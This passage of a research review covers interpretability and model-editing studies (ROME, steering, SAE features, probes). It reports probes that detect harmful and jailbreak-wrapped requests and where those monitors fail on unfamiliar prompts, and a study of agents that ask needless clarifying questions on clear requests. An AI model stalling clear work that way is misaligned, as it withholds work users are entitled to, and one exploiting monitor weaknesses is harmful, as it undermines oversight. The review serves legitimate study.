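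Bayat Makou and colleagues challenge the opposite inference, that different circuits imply different mechanisms. They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. Each prompt contained six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the sixth. They used four frequency bands and a control set that mixed them, with three separate samples of prompts for each. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

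Most of the difference between circuits for different bands was unrelated to word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.366, while two from the same band averaged only 0.385.

To test whether the remaining difference mattered, they started with the edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions. They then added the edges it had selected in only one, such as the band of rarest words, and measured how much accuracy improved on each condition:

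transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the condition where the edges were found

If the extra edges raised accuracy by 20 points on their own band and by 18 on the others, transfer efficiency would be 0.9. A value near 1 means the edges help with words of any frequency, and a value near 0 means they help only with words in their own band. The averages for the five models ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1–3%, so the larger circuit size alone did not explain the gain.

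When Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped internal activations between bands, the results also supported a common mechanism. In a separate check, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. Their method detected the difference in both structure and behaviour. This makes the main result more convincing, because it shows that the method can detect two mechanisms when they exist.

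However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. That is plausible, because in a second task on subject–verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger and the pattern reversed in four of the five models. The experiments could not detect differences between token positions or between features within one component.

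These results are evidence from trained language models for the non-uniqueness that others had proved in theory or counted in tiny networks. They also suggest that researchers can address it by repeating the search and keeping the edges that recur. In all but the smallest model, the edges that ACDC selected in most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Rai and colleagues varied the prompts more, and their circuits often did not transfer from one variant to another. Besides indirect objects, they tested addition, copying sequences, and questions about which object is in which box. Across the four tasks and three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. To avoid mistaking sampling noise for failure, they estimated how much each score would vary with a different sample of test prompts and counted only drops larger than that.

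In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts. In 86 pairs only one of the two did, and in 7 neither did. Questions about boxes account for 101 of the pairs, so these totals mostly describe that task. The circuits transferred in both directions in all nine pairs of copying variants, which agrees with the findings of Bayat Makou and colleagues. Models may handle copying in much the same way whatever the words are.

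Circuits for the box questions can transfer badly. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Yet the circuits for the two questions had a Jaccard index of 0.41, higher than the 0.385 for same-band copying circuits in the largest Pythia model. Those figures come from different models and search methods, but they illustrate why overlap alone can't show whether two circuits use the same mechanism. In Rai and colleagues' comparisons, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one.

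Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which edges score highly on each one, then finding a separate circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses and test whether the resulting circuits behave differently.

The low reuse of neurons is also compatible with a single mechanism. Li and Subramani counted how many neurons recurred, which doesn't show whether the neurons found for one prompt could perform the same function on another. Different neurons might carry out the same computation, as different edges did in the copying task. The indirect-object result is evidence against a single mechanism for at least some features, since the ones that mattered seemed to depend on the particular name.

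### Why removing a shared component is not a targeted change

Suppose someone wants to stop a model from answering one kind of question, so they remove the components in the circuit for that task. If the model also uses those components for arithmetic and science questions, it will get worse at them too.

Choosing neurons instead of whole components reduces the damage to other tasks but doesn't eliminate it. When another task's neurons were removed, Gemma 2 2B still lost 26–31% of its accuracy on addition, the colour questions and both sets of science questions. When each task's own neurons were removed, it lost all of its accuracy on addition and 55–72% on the other three. Some of the cross-task damage may come from similarities between tasks, because three of the six use multiple-choice questions. Even so, removing neurons can seriously harm performance on other tasks despite a large specificity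 gap.

If most of the important neurons differ from prompt to prompt, removing the few that recur may leave the behaviour intact on many inputs, as it did for indirect objects. Removing every neuron that matters on any prompt would cover more inputs but would probably affect more tasks.

These results concern removing components, and a smaller change to a shared component could still affect only one task. An MLP block may serve many tasks through different directions in its output, so changing one direction might not affect the other tasks. Li and Subramani accept that their findings apply less directly to such changes. They are more concerned about methods that edit a whole weight matrix to change one fact, because the same matrix may support many other behaviours.

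## Experiments that edit or steer at the located site

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) edits a single weight matrix to change one fact that a model recalls. Meng and colleagues designed it partly to test whether GPT-2 XL recalls facts in the MLP blocks of its middle layers, as causal tracing had suggested. If it does, changing one of those blocks should replace a fact and leave others unchanged.

ROME treats the block's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. A key is a vector that identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle, and a value is a vector that carries what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method takes three steps:

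1. Find the key k. Run the model on 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name, and average the block's internal activations at the last token of the name.
2. Find the new value v. Search for an output of the block that makes the model answer "Paris", while keeping its predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
3. Change W so that it turns k into v, with as little effect as possible on other keys:

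new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the change falls mainly on directions that are rare in other subjects' keys. As a made-up example, suppose that all directions are equally common, k is (1, 0), and the block currently turns it into (2, 5). If the new value is (4, 1), the edit adds (2, −4) to the output for this key. It adds nothing for a subject with the key (0, 1), but adds half as much, (1, −2), for one with the key (0.5, 0.87). Unintended changes are therefore most likely for subjects whose keys are similar to k.

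On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so this test barely distinguishes the methods. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a harder set of false statements such as the one about Paris. They report that only ROME's edits both carried over to rephrased prompts and left related facts unchanged, and they took this to confirm that the middle MLP blocks store facts.

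The edits show that changing one block can override the model's answer, but not that the block stored the old fact or that editing a different one would have failed. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store any fact.

### Choosing which layer to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the connection one fact at a time. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLP outputs around a given layer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at that layer and scored the edit:

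rewrite score = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

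These figures partly reflect ROME's high scores, which averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last and left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, including rephrased prompts, and with editing methods whose scores varied more. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where the storage site seems even more likely to matter. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

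Causal tracing helped most with Fact Forcing, a task that imitates it. Hase and colleagues added noise to the subject's name, as tracing does, and edited the model to give the right answer anyway. When they edited by fine-tuning, tracing results explained about 3% more of the variance in edit success, which was statistically significant but too little to guide the choice of layer. They acknowledge that the task has little practical use, but it shows that tracing results barely predict edit success even when the editing task closely resembles tracing.

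One suggestion is that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one can override what the others contribute. Tracing was more useful for choosing which token to edit at than which layer, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject, where tracing had found its early peak.

### Edits at random heads

A good edit at the located site might still count as evidence for the location if edits elsewhere did worse. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that this comparison can mislead. They began with a known method for making Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, answer more truthfully. The method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, picks the 16 whose activations best separate true from false answers, and shifts each head's activations towards their average for true answers. This worked much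 better than doing the same to 16 random heads.

Wang and Veitch suspected that the comparison was unfair, because the method computes the shifts from the same activations that it uses to choose the heads, so a head with a poor probe score would also get a poor shift. They therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The trained edit at the 16 chosen heads did about as well as training the output weights of all the heads, but trained edits at random sets of 16 heads often did just as well.

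They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked as well as training across all the heads, and none of the five had a high probe score. If that proportion held across the model, about 200 heads would each be enough on their own, and it would make little sense to call any one of them the location of truthfulness.

The trained edits were less local than this suggests. Each edit added a fixed vector to a head's output, multiplied by a strength that depended on the current activations. Wang and Veitch restricted the vector to the chosen head but computed the strength from every head in the layer. Information from the 31 other heads could therefore affect how strongly an edit changed the chosen head's output. This makes the success of edits at random heads less surprising, since a trained edit, like the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues tested, can supply a computation that the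 site did not perform.

Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits cannot, by themselves, provide evidence of location in any useful sense. This is fair for trained edits, but a patch that uses values from an ordinary run leaves less room to tune the result. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas features for California ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they did not train the swap to produce "Sacramento", so its success was more informative about location.

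### Self-repair

Overlapping contributions also make it hard to judge a component by removing it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair by measuring two effects of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt and later layers can respond. If a layer adds 3 to the logit but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 1, later layers have made up the other 2.

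On factual prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was usually smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of information. In one example, after the researchers removed the output of the attention heads in layer 18, the heads in layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers barely changed. Some later MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for backup components, though Wang and colleagues had guessed that it explained those in GPT-2 small.

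Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar partial repair in models of several families and sizes. The amount of repair varied greatly between prompts, and later components sometimes overcorrected. The average effect of removing a component is therefore a poor guide to the effect on any one prompt.

### Wrong signs in mathematics

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, November 2026) used one procedure to locate and change the same behaviour in five models, which was writing a wrong plus or minus sign partway through a calculation. In one example, Qwen 2.5 72B gave a determinant as 323 instead of 83 because it wrote one minus sign where it needed a plus. Every later step followed correctly from that mistake.

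The two tasks were computing 4×4 determinants and integrating by parts, both of which require the model to keep track of alternating signs. The researchers collected solutions in which only a sign was wrong, along with correct solutions for comparison. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction to change and the success criteria. They recorded their predictions before scoring another 2,253 cases, and 23 of the 29 predictions they could evaluate were correct.

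In each test, the researchers gave the model its own solution up to the sign in question. They applied the logit lens at every layer to measure the lead of the sign it had written over the alternative, and noted the layer where this lead was largest. In 70–100% of errors, depending on the model and task, that layer was in the last quarter. The lead usually peaked there for correct signs too, except in Gemma on determinants.

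A few late MLP blocks contributed most to the lead. In Qwen, layers 75 and 78 pushed towards a minus whichever sign the model was writing, and layer 77 opposed them when the model was writing a plus. In Llama 3.3 70B, layer 79 strengthened whichever sign was already ahead. Removing one block's contribution along the sign direction seldom made much difference. Removing the contributions of five blocks together cut the wrong sign's lead on determinants by 4.25 logits in Llama and 2.52 in Qwen, more than for any of 40 random sets of five layers. In Mistral and Phi-4, even removing five together had almost no effect.

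Agarwal and colleagues then subtracted the sign direction at the chosen layers to make a minus less likely. On the held-out cases, the strongest dose flipped between 4% and 93% of the minus signs in the faulty solutions. The highest figure is for Llama on integration and rests on 13 flips in 14 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 70%. A random change of the same size flipped only one sign in 923 cases across the whole experiment. The table combines both batches, with determinants first and integration second:

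| Model | Minus signs flipped in faulty solutions | Correct minus signs broken | Correct plus signs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 39% / 54% | 59% / 37% | 10% / 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 34% / 76% | 63% / 75% | 79% / 93% |
| Phi-4 14B | 3% / 4% | 1% / 0% | 4% / 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 81% | 95% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28% / 37% | 42% / 0% | 0% / no cases |

In Llama, the direction indicates whether the sign is a minus, but not whether a minus is correct. If 50 of 100 minus signs in its determinants were wrong, subtracting the direction would correct at most 18 of those 50 and break about 47 of the 50 that were right. Some of the flips in the first column also did harm because the original sign was right, including 9 of Llama's 42 flips on determinants.

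The tests also covered only the next token. Full solutions under strong steering often ended without a readable answer, so the researchers could not score enough of them to tell whether flipping the sign restored the calculation.

### Whether "late" is a location

Phi-4 is the main evidence for the paper's title. Between 97% and 100% of its errors peaked late, the highest share of any model, yet steering hardly affected it. But the last quarter of the network contains 10 layers in Phi-4 and 20 in Llama, so it is a much coarser location than a head or a direction. The late peak may also have little to do with sign errors, because the sign's lead peaked late in four of the five models even on simple subtraction problems, which the models almost always got right. The logit lens decodes each layer as if it were the last, which may favour late layers whatever the task.

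On a finer measure, Phi-4 is the least localised of the five models. Its contributions to the sign were spread fairly evenly over about 15 late layers, while the other models relied on a few. The results could therefore mean that a concentrated mechanism is easier to steer than a diffuse one, which is the opposite of the paper's message.

Phi-4 was also much more confident, with a median lead of 17.8 logits for the wrong sign on determinants. A push that moves the lead by 5 logits would flip a sign that was ahead by 3 but not one ahead by 17.8, even if it acted on the right mechanism. However, when Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the strength of the push to each case, they still flipped only about half of Phi-4's signs, so the margin is probably not the whole explanation. Redundancy doesn't fully account for the result either, because removing the contributions of the 15 most important layers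 reduced the lead by only 1.34 logits, leaving most of the lead unexplained.

The paper's results don't fit well with its suggestion that layers pushing a fixed sign are easier to steer than layers strengthening a sign already chosen. Llama, the clearest example of strengthening, had the highest flip rate on integration, and Qwen, the clearest example of a fixed push, had lower rates than Llama on both tasks. The more secure finding is that nobody could have predicted which model would resist steering just from knowing that the signs peaked late.

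### Editing where a fact is looked up

Experiments on unlearning give better evidence that mechanistic knowledge can help. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguished components that look up a fact from components that turn it into an answer. If an edit changes only how the model expresses a fact, a differently worded question may still retrieve it. They predicted that editing the lookup stage would be more robust, and that methods that rank components by their effect on the output would tend to choose the wrong stage.

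They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one task, they changed the sport that the model associated with 16 or 64 athletes. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations and chose the MLP blocks where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. For CounterFact, they used path patching to find the components that write the answer, and then the MLP blocks that feed into those components. They fine-tuned only the chosen MLP blocks, and compared this with fine-tuning the whole model and with fine-tuning weights chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching or at random.

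All the methods trained the model to complete a sentence. When the researchers tested the edited models with multiple-choice questions about the same athletes, edits to the lookup layers produced the new answer more often than any alternative, by over 40 percentage points. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, to test whether the models would recover the true sports of the other half. The models recovered about 20% of these after edits to the lookup layers, and up to 63% after edits chosen by causal tracing.

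Probes gave similar results. After most other edits, they could still decode the original sport from the early layers, almost perfectly in some cases. This evidence is partly circular, because Guo and colleagues had also used probes to choose the lookup layers. The multiple-choice and retraining tests don't have that problem.

The advantage did not appear in every task. Most methods did about equally well at changing the sport of every basketball player, for example. The retraining test was informative only for the small sets of athletes, because for a whole sport the model could predict the other half from the pattern, and for CounterFact no method's edits were easy to reverse.

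These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who compared layers for individual facts and mostly asked whether an edit took hold. Guo and colleagues compared parts with different functions and asked whether the old fact remained in the model after the edit. The success of Guo and colleagues depended on knowing what the layers did, which they could not have learned from a score of each layer's effect on the output.

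### An agent that asks too many questions

Identifying a mechanism doesn't guarantee that a local edit will beat an ordinary one. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, October 2026) studied models that ask for clarification when a request is already clear. For example, a model might see three items, only one of them a draft for Sam, and be told to ship the Sam draft. Four of the five models tested asked an unnecessary question 84–90% of the time, and Phi-4 did so 36% of the time. Of 13 candidates, only these five could follow the format and sometimes acted and sometimes asked.

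A rule-based overseer labelled the unnecessary questions, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators. The researchers used these labels to find a direction in activation space that separated asking from acting. Shifting the activation along this direction at one layer turned 72–100% of unnecessary questions in held-out cases into actions. Random directions, tested only with a smaller shift, changed at most one case in any model. With that smaller shift, the learned direction changed 75% of cases in Phi-4 and 12–20% in the other models.

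Phi-4 was therefore the easiest model to steer in this study and the hardest in the study of signs, which is good evidence that resistance to steering depends on the behaviour and not just on the model. Phi-4 asked unnecessary questions only about a third of the time, so its tendency to ask may have been weaker than its tendency to produce wrong signs, but neither study compared the two directly.

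In Qwen, the researchers also avoided the kind of damage seen with minus signs by steering only when one probe indicated that the request was clear and another indicated that the model was about to ask a question. Across three runs, total failures in 200 new cases fell from 86–95 to 16–24, and the model asked only two to four fewer of its roughly 93 necessary questions. Nobody had found a comparable signal for telling wrong minus signs from right ones.

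The researchers then tried to make the correction permanent by training low-rank adapters, one limited to the layers around the steering site and the other free to change every layer. To pass, an edit had to halve both the number of times the overseer intervened and the overseer's total workload, lose no more than 10 of every 100 necessary questions, and lower the score on a test of general ability by no more than 5 points.

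| Model | Unnecessary questions flipped by steering | Runs passed, local edit | Runs passed, edit to all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 97% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 72% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 95% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In Qwen, training every layer made the model too reluctant to ask questions, while with the local edit it still asked most of the necessary ones. In Gemma, the local edit stopped the model from asking at all. Further tests suggest that Gemma's edit covered too few layers. Gemma could not learn the correction with 3 layers edited, and with 8 to 12 it learned never to ask. It learned to ask when necessary only with 18 of its 26 layers edited, whereas Qwen needed only 8 of 36.

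Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict which models would suit a local edit. They first measured how much the direction for asking overlapped with the direction for a general style of replying with questions. The overlap was low in Qwen and high in Gemma, so they predicted that local edits would work in models with low overlap. OLMo had the lowest overlap of all, and its local edit failed. They then added the depth of the steering site to the rule, which changed the prediction for Phi-4, but in the first run neither version correctly predicted the edit's outcome. They stopped there, as planned if the predictions failed, because another rule fitted to five models would have meant little.

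This rules out two simple predictors, but others may exist. They would be hard to identify in a study of this size, because the local edit succeeded consistently in only one model. The setting was also deliberately artificial, with short requests and three items to choose from.

### What a researcher needs besides a location

A simple calculation shows why two equally well-located components can respond differently. Suppose that a component adds d logits to one answer's lead, and later components make up a share s of whatever someone removes. Removing it then lowers the lead by

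d × (1 − s)

If removing a component directly lowers the answer's lead by d = 4 logits, and self-repair in later layers restores a fraction s = 0.7 of that, the lead falls by 1.2 logits. The answer changes only if the original lead was smaller than that. A single run of the model gives the original lead. To estimate s, a researcher has to remove the component and let the later layers respond, preferably on many prompts, because self-repair varies so much. Removing several components together can reveal redundancy that testing them separately would miss.

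The calculation treats s as positive, but some components oppose the answer. In Qwen, layer 77 counteracted the push towards minus signs, so an edit that accidentally weakened that layer could cause the errors the researcher wanted to prevent. Strengthening the layer might be a better correction than subtracting minus signs everywhere, though Agarwal and colleagues did not try this. Researchers who look only for components that support the wrong answer would miss this option.

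The remaining question is what else uses the same component or direction. Circuits for different tasks often share components, and the minus-sign direction was used for both right and wrong answers. If the change worsens performance on other tasks or on inputs the model already handles correctly, the options are to find a more specific direction or, as in the agent study, a reliable signal for when to intervene.

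## Comparisons with prompting, fine-tuning and probes

An intervention can pass all these checks and still not be worth using. Suppose a model gives safe answers to 60% of risky requests. Steering it along a chosen direction raises this to 80%, while steering along a random direction has no effect. That is good evidence that the chosen direction matters. But if adding one sentence to the prompt raises the figure to 90%, someone who only wants safer answers should add the sentence.

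Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability methods should be compared with prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, to show how much they add to what simpler methods already achieve. They call comparing interpretability methods only with one another "grading on a curve". Comparing with a random direction tests whether the location matters, but it can't replace these baselines, because nobody would use a random direction in practice.

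The highest-scoring method isn't always the right choice, because fine-tuning needs training examples and users can sometimes override a prompt with a jailbreak, a request worded to get around a model's safeguards. Two methods may also work better together. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), adding activation steering to a prompt consistently made models follow instructions more accurately than the prompt alone, although some models wrote less coherently.

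### Steering towards 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, the model has to answer an unrelated instruction and work the bridge into its response. They tested 500 concepts, taken from automatically written labels for SAE features, on two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

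Another language model scores each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a fluent paragraph about the bridge scores zero if it ignores the instruction.

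For each concept, the supervised methods had up to 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt from the concept's description. Wu and colleagues also tested how well some of the methods could detect the concept in a text. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it (0.5 is no better than guessing).

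| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a small trained change to activations | — | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (2B model, 20 concepts) | — | 0.676 |
| Low-rank adapter (LoRA) | — | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
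| SAE feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | — |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It takes almost no computation once you have the examples, and it did better than SAE features at both detecting concepts and steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so a direction that detects a concept well can still work poorly for making the model produce it.

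The SAEs' poor results are partly due to their feature labels. Choosing features using the training examples, rather than by their labels, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

The ranking also doesn't clearly separate interpretability methods from other methods. The benchmark classes LoReFT, which came second, as fine-tuning, but it works by changing activations, and Orgad and colleagues list this family of methods among the practical successes that interpretability research inspired.

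Prompting has an advantage on this test because every concept comes with a description in words, and the models were trained to follow written instructions. Its score rose from about 0.71 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, a bigger gain than any other method's. An unwanted behaviour that nobody can describe, or that persists despite instructions, would be a harder test for prompting.

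### What later work changed

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend SAEs by using better labels. They matched SAE features in the larger Gemma model to tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange forums. They removed features that seemed to have little influence on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each. With tags from several forums, steering scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though prompting still did better.

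This is fair evidence that some SAE features are much better for steering than the original results suggested. But the test was easier, because Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the features that matched a tag well, whereas *AxBench* chose the concepts first and required every method to produce them. They also reused the LoRA score from the earlier paper instead of training LoRA on the new concepts. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

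That LoRA score may have been too low. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026), LoRA scored 0.914 on 500 AxBench concepts in the smaller Gemma model, compared with about 0.64 in the original study. The set-ups differ, so the size of the improvement is only approximate, but matching the older LoRA score now looks less impressive.

Prompting no longer leads every comparison. *Steer Like the LLM* trains activation steering to imitate the changes that a prompt makes inside the model, so its results partly depend on prompting. The paper reports higher scores than prompting and several versions of LoRA at one layer of each Gemma model. The gain over prompting came from expressing the concept more strongly, and in the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

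Another 2026 paper, *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, steered models towards six levels of thinking used in education, such as "understand" and "evaluate". Steering with optimised sparse features beat steering with ordinary dense directions on five of the six, though the margin for "evaluate" was only 1.399 to 1.389. Sparse features can therefore be competitive with other steering methods, but this comparison doesn't show whether steering is a better choice than prompting.

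### Detecting harmful requests

SAEs should work well for detection if their features match the model's own concepts, because a detector only has to read the model's activations. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to generalise better than a plain linear probe on all the activations, because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

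The probes were trained on about 4,000 prompts. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, and some harmful-looking text appeared inside an innocent task, such as counting its words. To test whether the probes worked on unfamiliar inputs, a separate set of 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and innocent tasks.

The plain probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the sparse probe did nearly as well as the plain one on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

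They also trained plain probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. On familiar prompts, the AUROC was only 0.002 lower than with a probe trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar prompts it was 0.048 lower. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered little on familiar data but helped the probe generalise.

The SAE did help to clean the data. One of its best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before training, which also benefited the plain probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simpler methods could also expose such problems, and that adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve the combined predictions.

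Marks, who co-wrote the earlier work on sparse feature circuits, objected that these experiments don't test whether SAEs find the right concepts. Even a perfect set of features might not produce a better sparse probe, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. He proposed a fairer test, in which a person reads the features and excludes those that shouldn't influence the decision. He also argued that a linear probe used only as a classifier isn't really interpretability, because nobody uses its direction to understand the model.

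Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, so a large gap counts against SAEs whatever the cause. Both points are reasonable. The experiment provides strong evidence about which detector to use for this task, but weaker evidence about whether SAE features describe the model's computation.

More recent results suggest that plain probes are less reliable than they seemed, but do not show that SAE probes are better. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests clearly beat methods based on words alone when the prompts were designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset also did not carry over to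 another.

Goodfire argues that most tests have used clean labels and familiar data, and may therefore undervalue SAE probes. That doesn't fully account for the DeepMind result, where the plain probe's advantage was greatest on unfamiliar prompts.

### Missed hazards in clinical messages

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether interpretability methods could correct a model's mistakes in medical triage. Physicians judged that 144 of the 400 short cases in the dataset contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of these hazards (45%), while a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The paper describes this as a gap between the information the model encodes and its output.

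Basu and colleagues tried four ways to close the gap. The first used Steerling-8B, a model built to pass information through 33,732 named concepts that a person can override. The second trained an SAE on Qwen's activations and set 20 hazard-related features to their average values in cases that Qwen had got right.

The other two methods were nearly the same. Both averaged Qwen's activations over the hazards it had caught, subtracted the average over those it had missed, and added the resulting direction while the model ran, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. The paper calls the layer 22 version activation patching, but that version didn't replace an activation with its value from another run.

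| Intervention | Strength | Misses corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | — | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | — | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, SAE features | 1 or 2 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at layer 22 | 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at layer 22 | 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at layer 23 | 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
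| Qwen, direction at layer 23 | 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction | 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction | 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling figures cover only the cases written by physicians. Steerling's best result came from switching off hazard concepts, but switching off random concepts corrected more misses, so the effect probably had little to do with hazards.

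The Qwen directions did no better than a random one at low strength, but they helped at high strength. The best result, at the greatest strength tested, would raise the number of hazards detected from 65 to 80. A stronger push might have done better or begun to cause more harm. The researchers calculated the direction from the same hazards they tested it on, which may make the result look better than it is. The counts also leave out benign cases, where a push towards raising the alarm could do the most damage.

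The SAE result is weak evidence against SAEs in general. The SAE had 16,384 features but was trained on only 62,662 token activations, fewer than four per feature. On average, 1,455 features were active per token, which is hardly sparse for activations with 3,584 dimensions. The analysis linked 3,695 features to hazards, more than a fifth of the total, so a statistical link did little to identify useful ones.

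Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Even random features changed no answers, whereas a random direction at a later layer changed 14. The intervention may have been too weak or failed to take effect. Measuring how much it changed the next-token scores would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

### How large is the gap?

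Many of Qwen's 79 misses may have been scoring errors. A program searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and counted a hazard as missed if it found none. But Qwen had been prompted to help a care coordinator, so it could naturally give advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program didn't detect. With a better list of phrases, the number of hazards detected rose from 65 to 105. At least 40 of the 79 supposed misses therefore contained a warning, more than twice as many as the best intervention corrected.

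Basu and colleagues see no bias in the comparison because the same program scored the answers with and without steering. However, the program also determined which cases went into the two averages used to calculate the steering direction. That direction may therefore partly represent how Qwen words a warning, and some of the 19 corrections may only be changes of wording.

The paper's gap of 53 percentage points is also hard to interpret, because it subtracts a detection rate of 45% from an AUROC of 98%, and these measure different things. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of all cases correctly and the model 70%, using the original list of phrases. The probe had also learned from labelled examples, while the model had only a prompt.

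Another problem is where the cases came from. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, but 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A classifier that called every physician-written case a hazard, without considering its medical content, would have an AUROC of

(132/144 + 188/256) / 2 ≈ 0.83

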